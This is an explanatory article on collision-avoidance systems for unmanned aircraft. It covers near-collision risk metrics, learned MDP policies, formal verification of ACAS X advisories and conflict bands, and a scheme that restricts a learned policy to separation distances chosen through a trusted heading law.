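# Restricting a learned collision-avoidance policy for unmanned aircraft to verified safe actions

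## What must a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft do, and how is it judged?

A collision-avoidance system detects nearby air traffic and, when two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, selects a manoeuvre to keep them apart. Airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s, and their crews fly the manoeuvre. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to watch for traffic, so sensors and software have to do more of the work of spotting other aircraft and turning away from them, which engineers call detect and avoid (DAA). A computer can use simulated flights to work out a strategy for when and how the aircraft should turn. In simulation, this strategy can beat rules that engineers write by hand, but persuading a regulator to trust it is harder. One proposed solution is to let the strategy choose only among actions that a simpler, trusted control law allows.

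Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying north at 30 metres per second towards a point 1,000 m ahead. A light aeroplane at the same height is 500 m north and 1,200 m east of the unmanned aircraft, flying due west at 60 metres per second. (The speeds come from *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016); the positions are invented.) The unmanned aircraft, which the system can control, is called the ownship, the aeroplane is the intruder, and the whole episode is an encounter. If both hold their course, the intruder passes behind the ownship, coming within 89 m of it after 19 seconds. That is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which usually means that two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other.

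If the ownship turns 20 degrees left at once, the gap grows to 157 m, which is just enough, but a 20-degree right turn shrinks it to 17 m. Either turn is a deviation, which is any departure from the planned path, whether or not it is needed. The system has to choose before anyone can know what the aeroplane's pilot will do, so the turn may prove unnecessary. If that pilot turns ten degrees left at the start, the two aircraft pass 265 m apart with the ownship still on its original course.

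### The last of three layers

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. Strategic separation is built into airspace design and flight plans; for instance, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Tactical separation happens in flight, when air traffic controllers give instructions or, around an airfield without controllers, pilots watch for other aircraft and keep clear. These two layers resolve most conflicts long before a collision is imminent. Collision avoidance handles the rest, mostly in the final minute before a potential impact.

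The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, uses the same order. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) adds that the last layer must not depend on equipment that the separation layer uses, because it has to work when that layer has failed. Planners also may not count on the last layer when they calculate how safe their separation rules are.

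A small drone may have much less than a minute to react. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Amazon Prime Air, whose drone must avoid crewed aircraft that may not be broadcasting their position. The drone can reliably detect and track such aircraft only when they are less than a kilometre away. In the encounter above, the two aircraft close at about 67 metres per second, so they would close a kilometre in about 15 seconds, and the drone needs part of that time to work out where the intruder is heading.

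Small drones also have fewer ways to avoid a collision. Airliners climb or descend, which they do better than they turn, and which keeps them on their route over the ground. Many unmanned aircraft climb poorly, and regulations also limit their height. In the United States, those under 55 pounds may generally fly no higher than 400 ft above the ground in uncontrolled airspace, according to the FAA's *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. Descending works only if the drone is high enough. Over Sheffield in March 2026, an operator brought a drone down from 100 m to 30 m to avoid a light aircraft that was circling low without a working transponder, as sUAS News' *‘Gender reveal’ stunt pilot slammed after drone mid-air near-miss* (2026) recounts from the official investigation. A drone already at 30 m would have had little room to descend. Designers of systems for unmanned aircraft therefore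 add turns to a reduced set of climbs and descents, and Sunberg and colleagues simulated turns alone.

### Near-collisions and the risk ratio

Engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) because real collisions are too rare to give usable statistics, and a simulator that treats each aircraft as a point cannot show whether two wings touched. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues trace the 500 ft by 100 ft cylinder that defines an NMAC to a 1983 safety study of the airliners' collision-avoidance system, whose engineers had the size of airliners in mind. Engineers customarily assume that at least ten NMACs occur for every collision.

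The cylinder is far too big for two small drones. Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest volume that would keep the ten-to-one ratio for pairs with wingspans of up to 25 ft, and put the minimum at 50 ft by 15 ft. Other studies use different thresholds. Sunberg and colleagues used a circle of 500 ft, since their simulated aircraft never change height. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, a 2023 study of urban air traffic, uses a horizontal NMAC threshold of 150 m and bases its risk figures on estimated collisions, which it defines as passes within 10 m. Callari and colleagues scored most intruders against a cylinder 7 m in radius and 7 m tall. Safety figures from these studies therefore can't be compared directly.

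The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the number of NMACs with the system divided by the number without it, over the same encounters. A ratio of 0 means no NMACs occur with the system, and 1 means there are as many as without it. Callari and colleagues applied this formula to their own smaller collision volume, simulating 10,000 encounters between a delivery drone and helicopters, light aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. With no avoidance, 980 encounters ended in a collision. The obvious rule of steering directly away from the spot where the intruder is expected to be closest reduced this to 81, a risk ratio of 81/980, or 8.3%.

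Their second rule accounts for a camera's measuring bearing well but distance poorly. Because of this error, the intruder's true position probably lies somewhere in the plane that contains both flight directions. Steering out of that plane, on the side away from the intruder, left 34 collisions, or 3.5%.

Both totals include collisions that would not have happened if the drone had flown straight on. The manoeuvre itself caused 48 of the first rule's 81 collisions and 9 of the second rule's 34. The risk ratios also depend on the mix of traffic. Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 original collisions, and each rule avoided all but one of those. Without balloons, the risk ratios rise to about 19% and 8%.

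The room to manoeuvre also matters. In these runs the drone could move up to 30 m from its path in any direction. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room to 15 m, the order reversed, with 8.8% for the obvious rule and 12.7% for the cleverer one. The cleverer rule had mostly been sending the drone up or down, which worked well as long as there was enough vertical room.

### Unnecessary manoeuvres, and a fair comparison

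A drone that turned away from every aircraft in sight might have an excellent risk ratio but never complete a delivery, so Sunberg and colleagues used a second measure, the number of encounters in which the ownship deviated at all. Of 10,000 simulated encounters, 1,009 would have ended in an NMAC if the ownship had held its course. A system that turned in 4,000 of the 10,000 would therefore have turned unnecessarily at least 2,991 times. The tendency to turn unnecessarily is called conservatism.

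They count a slight turn the same as a U-turn because any departure from the plan may disrupt a schedule, spoil a mission or require a person to step in and monitor the flight. That is reasonable for a delivery network, but perhaps less so for a survey drone with time to spare. For crewed aircraft, the equivalent problem is needless alerts, and Katz and colleagues warn that pilots who get too many of them stop trusting the system.

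The two measures pull against each other, and nearly every system has some setting that trades one for the other. This makes it easy to compare two systems unfairly. Take two imaginary systems, each run at three settings over the same 10,000 encounters:

| Risk ratio | Deviations, system A | Deviations, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 8% | 2,600 | 2,300 |

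B is better in every row, but testing A only at its boldest setting and B only at its middle one would hide this. A would deviate less (2,600 against 2,800) and B would be safer (5% against 8%), so the results would not show which to choose. Plotting risk ratio against deviations for every setting gives a curve for each system, and the fair comparison is how many deviations each needs to reach the same risk ratio. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on how much risk the regulator will accept. Every system must also face the same encounters, down to the intruder's random turns, so Sunberg and colleagues reused the same random numbers for every system they tested.

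### How a computer finds a policy

To have a computer choose manoeuvres, engineers model the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The state is the position and heading of both aircraft at one moment. The actions are the manoeuvres the ownship can make. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action, and so account for the intruder's unpredictable turns. The reward is a score for each step, with penalties for deviating and for an NMAC. A policy maps every state to an action, and the computer must find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

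Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 100 points for a deviation and 10,000 for an NMAC. In some state, the chance of an NMAC is 10% if the ownship holds course and 0.5% if it turns. The average penalty is then 1,000 points for holding course and 150 for turning (100 for the deviation plus 50 for the remaining NMAC risk), so the ownship should turn. If the NMAC penalty were 500, the average would be 50 for holding course and 102.5 for turning, so the ownship should hold course. Engineers move an optimised system along its curve by changing the NMAC penalty and solving the problem again.

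Choosing an action requires looking more than one step ahead, because an ownship that holds its course now can still turn a second later. The value function gives the expected total future reward from each state if the ownship acts as well as possible from then on. The best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of the states that may follow.

Dynamic programming computes the value function by working backwards. As Katz and colleagues explain, the computer starts at the moment of collision, where the values are known, and steps back one moment at a time. At each step, it averages over the possible next states for each action and keeps the best result. In their example of a system that may climb or descend, the best policy sometimes delays when the intruder is at almost the same height, because a moment later it will be clearer whether the intruder will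 pass above or below.

The basic version of the method needs a finite list of states. Two aircraft moving in two dimensions have six continuous coordinates (two for position and one for heading for each aircraft), and a grid with only 20 points along each coordinate would have 64 million entries. Value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the value function, can use a sample of states instead. In each round, the computer simulates one step from each sampled state under every action and fits a formula to the results. The next round uses this formula to estimate values for states outside the sample.

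This fitted version is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a policy from sampled experience of states, actions and rewards. Sunberg and colleagues, who used it, call it approximate dynamic programming, a field that overlaps with reinforcement learning. All the experience comes from a simulator, and the learning ends before the aircraft takes off. The policy stays fixed in flight, so a regulator can examine it in its final form.

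### Rules people can read and policies computers optimise

Sunberg and colleagues divide avoidance systems into two traditions. In one, engineers write the rules by hand and keep them simple enough for a regulator to follow. Sunberg and colleagues call such a set of rules a trusted resolution logic (TRL), and mathematicians can sometimes prove that it has the necessary safety properties. In the other, a computer searches for the best action in every state without being limited by a TRL. The result is called a directly optimised policy. Regulators and operators are often wary of these policies, and Sunberg and colleagues concede that this wariness is sometimes justified. Such a policy may do well in a million simulated encounters even though no one can explain why it turns left in one state and right in a neighbouring state. The case for using it therefore depends on testing, and the testing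 tools take time and money to build.

TCAS, the system on today's airliners, consists of hand-written rules, but it has so many that even a small change can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, according to Katz and colleagues. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer optimised. Regulators have accepted it, although optimisation makes a system harder to approve.

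Sunberg and colleagues proposed combining the two traditions. Given a separation distance D, their trusted law picks the heading closest to the goal that keeps the ownship at least that far from the intruder, provided the intruder flies straight on and such a heading exists. The learned policy only sets D, moment by moment. In the encounter at the start, a D of 152 m would produce a turn of about 18 degrees to the left, and a D of 305 m a turn of about 63 degrees to the right. The policy can set the smaller D when the intruder seems likely to pass clear and the larger one when it does not. Sunberg and colleagues argue that if regulators have certified the trusted law for a range of D, they should also be able to trust a policy that only chooses values within that range.

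## What does it take to prove that an avoidance action is safe?

Sunberg and colleagues' argument works only if someone has proved that the trusted law is safe, and a turn or a climb can't be proved safe on its own. A proof has to specify an action, the region of states in which the action works, and the assumptions about how both aircraft fly. In the opening encounter, the action is a turn of about 18 degrees to the left, the region is the single starting state, and the main assumption is that the aeroplane holds its course. The two aircraft then pass 152 m apart, which just avoids an NMAC. If the aeroplane's pilot turns ten degrees right at the same moment, the calculation no longer applies, and the aircraft pass 60 m apart.

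### Trusted, formally verified, tested

Engineers test a system in simulation by flying it through many made-up encounters and counting the failures. The result covers only the encounters in the sample, but these can include noisy sensors and erratic pilots, which are hard to put into a proof. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds in every case the model allows. The proof is usually confirmed by a theorem prover, a program that checks each step. A trusted system is one that people accept, perhaps because of a proof, test results, long service or rules simple enough to read.

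Trying to prove that software is correct can reveal errors that testing misses. *How Formal Methods Impels Discovery*, by Butler, Hagen and colleagues, describes a NASA project to compute which headings, speeds and climb rates a pilot should avoid because of nearby traffic. The team's functions passed more than 10,000 test cases. When the team tried to prove the functions correct, they found that in some very rare geometries the functions missed a boundary between safe and dangerous headings, so a display could show a dangerous heading in green. They repaired the functions and finished the proof in December 2009, almost two years after the project began.

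A proof also covers only the property being proved. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek (2010), in *Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms*, call a conflict-detection algorithm correct if it misses no conflict. As they point out, an algorithm that always raised the alarm would meet this definition, which puts no limit on false alarms. A verified system can therefore still be very conservative.

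### A safe region for one climb

ACAS X gives pilots vertical advice only, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not climb". In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an advisory is provably safe. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight over the ground at constant speed and that the intruder's vertical speed never changes. They also assumed that the ownship's pilot obeys, accelerating upwards at a quarter of g (about 8 ft/s²) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

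An obedient pilot can still fly infinitely many paths, because nothing stops the pilot from pulling harder or climbing faster than the advice requires. Jeannin and colleagues get round this by following only the laziest obedient path, which they call the nominal trajectory. Let v be the ownship's starting vertical speed and V the advised one, both relative to the intruder, and let a be the minimum acceleration. After t seconds on the nominal trajectory, the ownship has gained a height of

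- vt + ½at² while it is still accelerating, and
- Vt − (V − v)²/2a once it has reached V.

Every other obedient path lies on or above the nominal trajectory. An intruder is therefore clear of every obedient path if it is more than 100 ft below the nominal trajectory whenever it is within 500 ft horizontally. The advisory's safe region is the set of starting states for which this condition holds at every future moment.

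Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height, approaching head-on at a combined 800 ft/s. The ownship is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and must gain 100 ft before the intruder comes within 500 ft. It reaches that climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 ft, and takes another 2.45 seconds to climb the remaining 61 ft. The distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 4,440 ft in those 5.55 seconds, so the intruder must start at least about 4,900 ft away.

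Few encounters are exactly head-on, but Jeannin and colleagues showed that the others can be treated as head-on as long as both aircraft fly straight. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line, so only the part of the NMAC cylinder that the line crosses is relevant. If the line passes 300 ft to one side of the ownship, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a cylinder radius of 400 ft instead of 500 ft.

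They then proved the main theorem in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The theorem is that no NMAC ever occurs if the encounter starts inside a safe region and every new advisory passes the test when ACAS X issues it, however many times the advice changes. All the quantities, including the size of the cylinder and the pilot's acceleration, are symbols in the proof, so the theorem also holds for other values.

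The condition covers every future moment, which makes it easy to understand but slow to check. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second version that uses only inequalities about the current state, and proved the two equivalent. Moving the safety proof from one version to the other took more than 200 manual proof commands. Prebet and Platzer (2026) have since cut this to 16 in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, which makes it more practical to redo a proof when the design changes.

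### Slow pilots, and advice that can be corrected

Pilots take time to react, so the ACAS X specification allows them five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three for a stronger one that follows. If the ownship in the example stays level for those five seconds, the intruder covers another 4,000 ft, so it must start about 8,900 ft away for the climb to be safe. At the opening encounter's closing speed of 67 metres per second, the same climb after the same delay needs a starting distance of about 860 m, close to the kilometre within which Amazon's drone can reliably track a light aeroplane.

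The proof allows the pilot to do anything during the delay, including starting a descent, so Jeannin and colleagues take the worst case, in which the ownship accelerates downwards the whole time. If that acceleration is limited to a sixth of g, the required distance in the example grows from its level-flight value to about 15,200 ft. At half of g, the usual limit in their model, it is about 36,200 ft, or six nautical miles. In that case, after five seconds the ownship would be 200 ft lower and descending at 4,800 ft/min, and it would have to stop the descent and regain the lost height before it could start gaining height on the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

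When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the engineers building ACAS X, the engineers objected that the test was too strict. ACAS X often begins with mild advice, such as "do not climb", and gives stronger advice only if the danger grows. Mild advice may be reasonable even if following it forever would end in an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker requirement, under which an advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe.

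To test this, they work out the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take while following the first advisory for a few seconds. If that advisory is a climb, they check whether the strongest available climb would clear the intruder from the end of the lowest path. If it would, it would also work from anywhere higher. Otherwise, they check whether reversing into a descent would work from the end of the highest path. The advisory is safeable if either option works and the first few seconds are also safe. They proved that a system that issues only safeable advisories never allows an NMAC.

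Their test rejects some safe advisories because its conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. It fixes the follow-up advisory at the start, whereas ACAS X chooses it later, with a better estimate of the ownship's position. An advisory can therefore fail because no single follow-up is safe for every path, even if a climb would be safe for the higher paths and a descent for the lower ones.

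### Checking the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues proved theorems about safe regions and then checked whether the advice in ACAS X's optimised table fell inside them. This work does not justify calling ACAS X "formally verified". The table stores scores only for certain states, and the system interpolates between them, which gives 29,212,664 interpolation regions and made a direct proof about the whole system infeasible.

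The researchers checked all 648 billion states in the advisory table. Each state is a combination of seven quantities, including the relative height, both vertical speeds, the distance and the previous advisory. They repeated the check for 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. The job took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test but another advisory would have passed.

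The strict test, which requires an advisory to be safe forever, was run only on the roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet issued any advice, and it produced about 15 billion counterexamples. Many of these were the mild early advisories that the engineers had defended, and the full ACAS X system resolved many of them by issuing further advice. The safeable test, run on all 648 billion states, left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples (at most 0.14% of the states), depending on the assumptions.

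In one counterexample to the strict test, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and head-on, closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, the ownship climbs through the intruder's height while they are still far apart and passes 560 ft above it. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship levels off after gaining about 70 ft, and the intruder passes about 30 ft above it. Unless later advice corrects this, the system causes an NMAC. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already addressing it in a revision.

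A counterexample to the safeable test is more worrying, because no later advice can make the encounter safe under the model's assumptions. In this one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart and closing slowly at 90 ft/s. The intruder starts 300 ft above the ownship and descends at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship descends at 2,000 ft/min. The table advises the ownship to keep descending. The strongest descent that ACAS X can then order is 2,500 ft/min, which is still slower than the intruder's, and the pilot could not respond to a climb order in time. Telling the ownship to climb from the start would have worked.

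The check also found between 11 and 14 billion states, about 2% of the table, in which no available advisory passed the safeable test. The table includes extreme states that aircraft hardly ever reach, and some advisories that fail the test would still work, so 2% is not the share of flights that would end in a collision. A learned policy restricted to provably safe actions would have none to choose from in these states, and the designer has to decide what the aircraft does then. The number of such states also depends on the assumptions. With a five-second delay, it rose from 11.6 to 14.2 billion when Jeannin and colleagues allowed for rougher flying by the pilot.

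Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification. It covered the stored points but not the interpolated values between them, included only one intruder, and assumed that both aircraft's positions were known exactly.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The weakest assumption in that work is that the intruder never changes course or vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a two-player game. The system first issues any advisory that passes the safety test. The ownship then picks an acceleration, and the intruder picks its own, which it may change any number of times before the ownship can respond. The ownship wins if an NMAC never happens.

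Two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can still make choices that clash, for example by both climbing. Although nobody expects the other pilot to be hostile, a guarantee that holds against a hostile intruder also holds against a confused one. To obtain this guarantee, Cleaveland and colleagues had to find a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing the ownship's acceleration that works whatever the intruder does.

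In the simplest version with a vertically manoeuvring intruder, the ownship avoids the intruder by out-accelerating it. Let c be the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration, up or down, and let a be the relative acceleration the ownship needs to pull away. The ownship accelerates upward at a + c until it is climbing fast enough relative to the intruder, then at c so that its relative climb rate doesn't fall. It can't match the intruder's actual acceleration because ACAS X tracks only position and velocity, so it must assume the intruder may accelerate at c.

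This works only if the ownship can accelerate at a + c. If the intruder is at least as agile as the ownship, there is no guarantee. Suppose the ownship in the level-flight example can accelerate at up to a quarter of g, and the intruder at up to an eighth. The ownship is then guaranteed only an eighth of g relative to the intruder. Climbing 100 ft clear takes 7.1 seconds instead of 5.55, and the intruder has to start about 6,200 ft away instead of 4,900. The formula for the safe region stays the same because it uses only relative heights and speeds, but the region shrinks for a given aircraft.

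Another problem with this version is that the model limits each aircraft's acceleration but not its climb rate. If the intruder accelerates upward at an eighth of g for ten seconds, it reaches about 2,400 ft/min, and the ownship has to reach 3,900 ft/min to climb faster by the advised 1,500 ft/min. Many aircraft can't climb that fast, and no one should count on a small drone to do so.

In a separate version, the intruder may turn or change speed horizontally, but Cleaveland and colleagues had to cap the closing speed and rule out an intruder that turns round and chases the ownship. An advisory must be safe at every closing speed from zero to the cap. If the cap is 1,000 ft/s, the original 4,900 ft becomes about 6,100 ft, even when the intruder is approaching at 800 ft/s. The intruder cannot manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once in any version, and they proved the more permissive safeable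 results only for vertical manoeuvres.

The two sets of theorems also give slightly different guarantees. Jeannin and colleagues covered every way of obeying the advice, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved that at least one way of flying avoids an NMAC, so the ownship has to fly that way. An autopilot may do this better than a human pilot, who would have to judge accelerations within seconds.

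The more freely the intruder is assumed to move, the more conservative the system becomes, and the effect grows quickly with time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives an example in which the intruder may accelerate vertically at up to 3 m/s². That could put it 150 m above or below its expected height after ten seconds, and 600 m after 20 seconds. Allowing for all of this would mean treating a huge block of sky as dangerous. The paper's system instead uses radio calls and the intruder's observed path to infer whether the intruder is complying, so it need not assume the worst throughout. This reduces needless manoeuvres, but the guarantee then depends on the inference being right.

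### Computing all the safe headings

Jeannin and colleagues start with an action and ask in which states it is safe. Restricting a policy requires the reverse, which is finding the safe actions in a given state. NASA's conflict-prevention bands show these actions for an intruder that flies straight. Narkawicz and colleagues give algorithms that divide all possible headings into red bands, which lead to a conflict, and green bands, which do not. The algorithms do the same for ground speeds and vertical speeds, changing one quantity at a time.

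In the opening encounter, with a required distance of 500 ft, the red bands cover headings from 18 degrees left of the ownship's course to 41 degrees right, and from 41 to 73 degrees left. The narrow green band between them contains the 20-degree left turn. A bigger turn can be less safe. If the pilot turned 60 degrees left, the ownship would fly in roughly the same direction as the aeroplane, which would catch up and pass 27 m away.

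At each edge of a red band, the ownship's path relative to the intruder just touches the circle it must stay out of. The algorithm computes these edges (four here), sorts them, and tests one heading in the middle of each band. If that heading leads to a conflict, the whole band is red.

To justify testing a single heading in each band, Narkawicz and colleagues define a function that measures how close the two aircraft will come, scaled so that values below 1 mean a conflict. The function is continuous, so it must equal 1 somewhere between a safe heading and a dangerous one. If the algorithm has found every heading at which the function equals 1, no band between those headings can contain both safe and dangerous headings. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete, and the earlier functions, which had passed 10,000 tests, had produced incomplete lists.

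Under their assumptions, every red heading leads to a conflict and every green one avoids it, so the bands are not conservative. But the assumptions are strong, because they require the ownship to change its velocity instantly, the intruder to keep a constant velocity, and both positions to be known without error. The typical settings, a separation of five nautical miles or 1,000 ft and a look-ahead of five minutes, are also meant for air traffic control rather than last-minute avoidance.

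With several intruders, a heading is red if it is red for any of them. Each new aircraft can only add red headings, so with enough traffic there may be no green ones left.

NASA's researchers extended this approach to unmanned aircraft in DAIDALUS. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues report in *DAIDALUS* that they also verified its detect-and-avoid algorithms in a theorem prover. In all this work, the proof concerns the algorithm. Narkawicz and Muñoz make clear that their verification assumes an ideal computer that handles real numbers exactly, and doesn't cover the software that actually runs. The difference can matter because real computers round numbers. Butler, Hagen and colleagues point out that rounding can turn a quantity that should be exactly zero at the edge of a band into a tiny negative number, and the program would then miss the edge.

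Other tools check the software itself. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes using one, CopilotVerifier, to verify an implementation of an algorithm that monitors whether an unmanned aircraft stays well clear of traffic. This makes it less likely that the software departs from the algorithm, but it does not address sensor errors or unexpected turns by the intruder.

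### Safe now, but not a second later

The bands look ahead for a fixed time, so they can miss a conflict that happens later. With a look-ahead of 30 seconds, the 60-degree left turn in the opening encounter would show as green, because the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other only after about 31 seconds. That might be harmless if the ownship can still turn away later, but otherwise the turn leaves it unable to avoid the conflict.

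Suppose the two level aircraft from the earlier example, closing at 800 ft/s, are 5,000 ft apart. Once a second, the ownship can choose only to hold its height, climb at 1,500 ft/min or descend at 1,500 ft/min. All three actions look safe one second ahead, because the aircraft will still be about 4,200 ft apart. But if the ownship holds its height for that second, a climb or descent can then change its height by only about 77 ft before the intruder is within 500 ft, so an NMAC is certain unless the intruder acts.

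To avoid this, engineers look for a control invariant set, which is a set of states that some controller can keep the aircraft in indefinitely. If the set contains no NMACs, an aircraft that stays in it will never have one. An action is acceptable only if it is safe while it lasts and leads to another state in the set. In the example, the ownship must start its climb or descent while the intruder is at least 4,900 ft away, so it may hold its height for another second only if the intruder is now at least 5,700 ft away.

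The idea predates ACAS X. In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry computed the largest set of starting states from which their conflict-resolution manoeuvres are safe. A larger set is better because every safe state left out means more forbidden actions and needless manoeuvres.

Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions can serve the same purpose. If a climb is permanently safe from the present state, it is still safe a second later, so the ownship can stay within the region by continuing to climb. Their safeable test allows milder advice for a few seconds, as long as a permanently safe option will still be available at the end.

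Sunberg and colleagues' trusted law also has this property, but only if the ownship can turn instantly and the intruder never turns. Under those assumptions, once the ownship is on a heading that keeps it at least D from the intruder, holding that heading keeps it at least D away for the rest of the encounter. A policy can therefore change D every second, and the ownship will always have a heading that achieves the smallest permitted value. A real aircraft takes several seconds to change heading, and if the intruder turns towards it during that time, there may be no heading left that achieves the smallest D.

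## How does a learned policy work inside a trusted avoidance law?

In the system that Sunberg and colleagues propose, the learned policy sets the separation distance D and the trusted law converts it into a heading. The law assumes that the intruder will fly straight, so D has to include some margin in case the intruder turns. A large fixed D would provide that margin but cause the unmanned aircraft to make many needless turns, so the policy varies D during the encounter.

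### How the trusted law picks a heading

At each time step, the law receives D and the positions and headings of both aircraft. It then does the following:

1. It lists candidate headings, evenly spaced around the full circle from the ownship's current heading.
2. For each candidate, it predicts how close the aircraft will come if the ownship flies that heading from now on and the intruder holds its course.
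3. It discards every candidate whose predicted miss distance is less than D.
4. From the rest, it returns the heading nearest to the direction of the goal.

If every candidate heading has a predicted miss distance below D, the law returns the one with the largest distance. A simple controller then banks the aircraft to follow the returned heading.

The prediction needs only a short formula. Let r be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and let v be its velocity relative to the ownship on the candidate heading. The aircraft are closest after

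τ = −(r · v) / |v|²

seconds. A negative result means that they are already moving apart, in which case they are closest now and the law sets τ to zero. The miss distance is the length of r + vτ.

Suppose the ownship is at the origin, flying along the x-axis towards its goal at 30 metres per second. The intruder is at (1000 m, 200 m), ahead and to the left, flying the opposite way at 60 metres per second. If neither turns, they pass 200 m apart after 11 seconds, just outside the NMAC radius of 152 m. The law tests headings spaced 10 degrees apart.

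For a 10-degree right turn, the ownship's velocity is (29.5, −5.2), so the intruder's relative velocity is (−89.5, 5.2). The formula gives a τ of 11.0 seconds. At that time the intruder is 258 m away, at a relative position of about (15, 257).

For a 90-degree right turn, the ownship's velocity is (0, −30) and the relative velocity is (−60, 30). This gives τ = (60,000 − 6,000)/4,500 = 12 seconds. The relative position is then (280, 560), so the miss distance is 626 m. An 80-degree turn would give 595 m.

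The policy may set D to 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 times the NMAC radius. In this encounter, the five values produce these headings:

| D | Heading returned | Predicted miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| 152 m | straight on | 200 m |
| 229 m | 10° right | 258 m |
| 305 m | 20° right | 314 m |
| 457 m | 50° right | 470 m |
| 610 m | 90° right | 626 m |

Gaining the last 150 m or so of separation requires turning an extra 40 degrees. No candidate gives more than 673 m of separation, so a D of 762 m, five times the radius, would trigger the fallback and turn the ownship 120 degrees to the right.

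The spacing of the candidates also matters. A 5-degree turn would already give 229 m, so the 10-degree steps make that turn twice as large as necessary. Sunberg and colleagues point out that very coarse steps can cause the law to miss a suitable path.

### What the policy can and cannot choose

The aircraft can fly only headings that the trusted law returns for one of the five values, because the policy never commands a turn or a bank angle.

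This restricts the policy more tightly than a list of safe headings would. In the example, 28 of the 36 candidates have a predicted miss distance of at least 152 m, but the policy can reach only five of them. For every D, there is a suitable heading nearer the goal than a left turn, so the policy can't turn left, even though a 90-degree left turn would miss the intruder by 268 m. Some of the lost options would have been useful, and in simulation the restricted policy deviated more often than an unrestricted one at the same level of risk.

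The protection this restriction gives depends largely on the smallest D the policy may choose. If D could be zero, the policy could switch the law off by requiring no separation. D can't be smaller than the NMAC radius, so the law never returns a heading that it predicts will end in an NMAC unless every candidate heading does.

The larger values of D allow for an intruder that turns. In the model, the intruder's heading changes at random, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second. These changes add up, so by the time the aircraft in the example pass each other, the intruder's sideways position has a standard deviation of roughly 200 m, which is as large as the predicted miss distance on the straight path. A D of 152 m is therefore risky here, but always using 610 m would mean a right-angle turn in an encounter that may well end harmlessly.

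The ownship also loses some of the margin while it turns. An aircraft in a level turn changes heading at a rate of g tan φ / speed, where φ is the bank angle. At 30 metres per second and the model's limit of 45 degrees of bank, the rate is about 19 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn takes nearly five seconds. If the ownship then holds the new heading, the aircraft pass 538 m apart instead of the 626 m the law predicted for an instant turn. The law recalculates at every step, so it can command a somewhat larger turn as the shortfall appears.

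In the worst encounters, where no heading achieves even 152 m, the policy has no effect on the heading because all five values of D trigger the same fallback. It can therefore make a difference only earlier, while the five values still lead to different headings.

### The encounter as a decision problem

Sunberg and colleagues model the encounter as an MDP to learn when a larger D is worthwhile. The action is the choice of D, and the state consists of each aircraft's position and heading, plus a flag that records whether the ownship has already deviated. The state and D determine the ownship's next position, so the intruder's turn is the only source of randomness.

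In the model, the ownship knows the intruder's position and heading perfectly, both aircraft fly at constant speed and height, and the intruder never reacts to the ownship. Sunberg and colleagues made these simplifications to keep the number of coordinates small. They suggest that even if the aircraft also changed speed and height, a later version could adjust the law using only the most important coordinates.

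The reward at each step is

R = −1 + 100 × [in goal] − 100 × [first deviation] − λ × [NMAC],

where each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The cost of one point per step discourages the ownship from taking its time, and the 100 points for the goal give it somewhere to go. Without these two terms, the ownship could avoid every NMAC by flying away for good after its first turn.

The deviation penalty is the same for turns of any size and applies only once per encounter, which is why the state includes the flag. Later turns add no penalty except for the time they take, so the policy has little incentive to limit D once the ownship has left its path.

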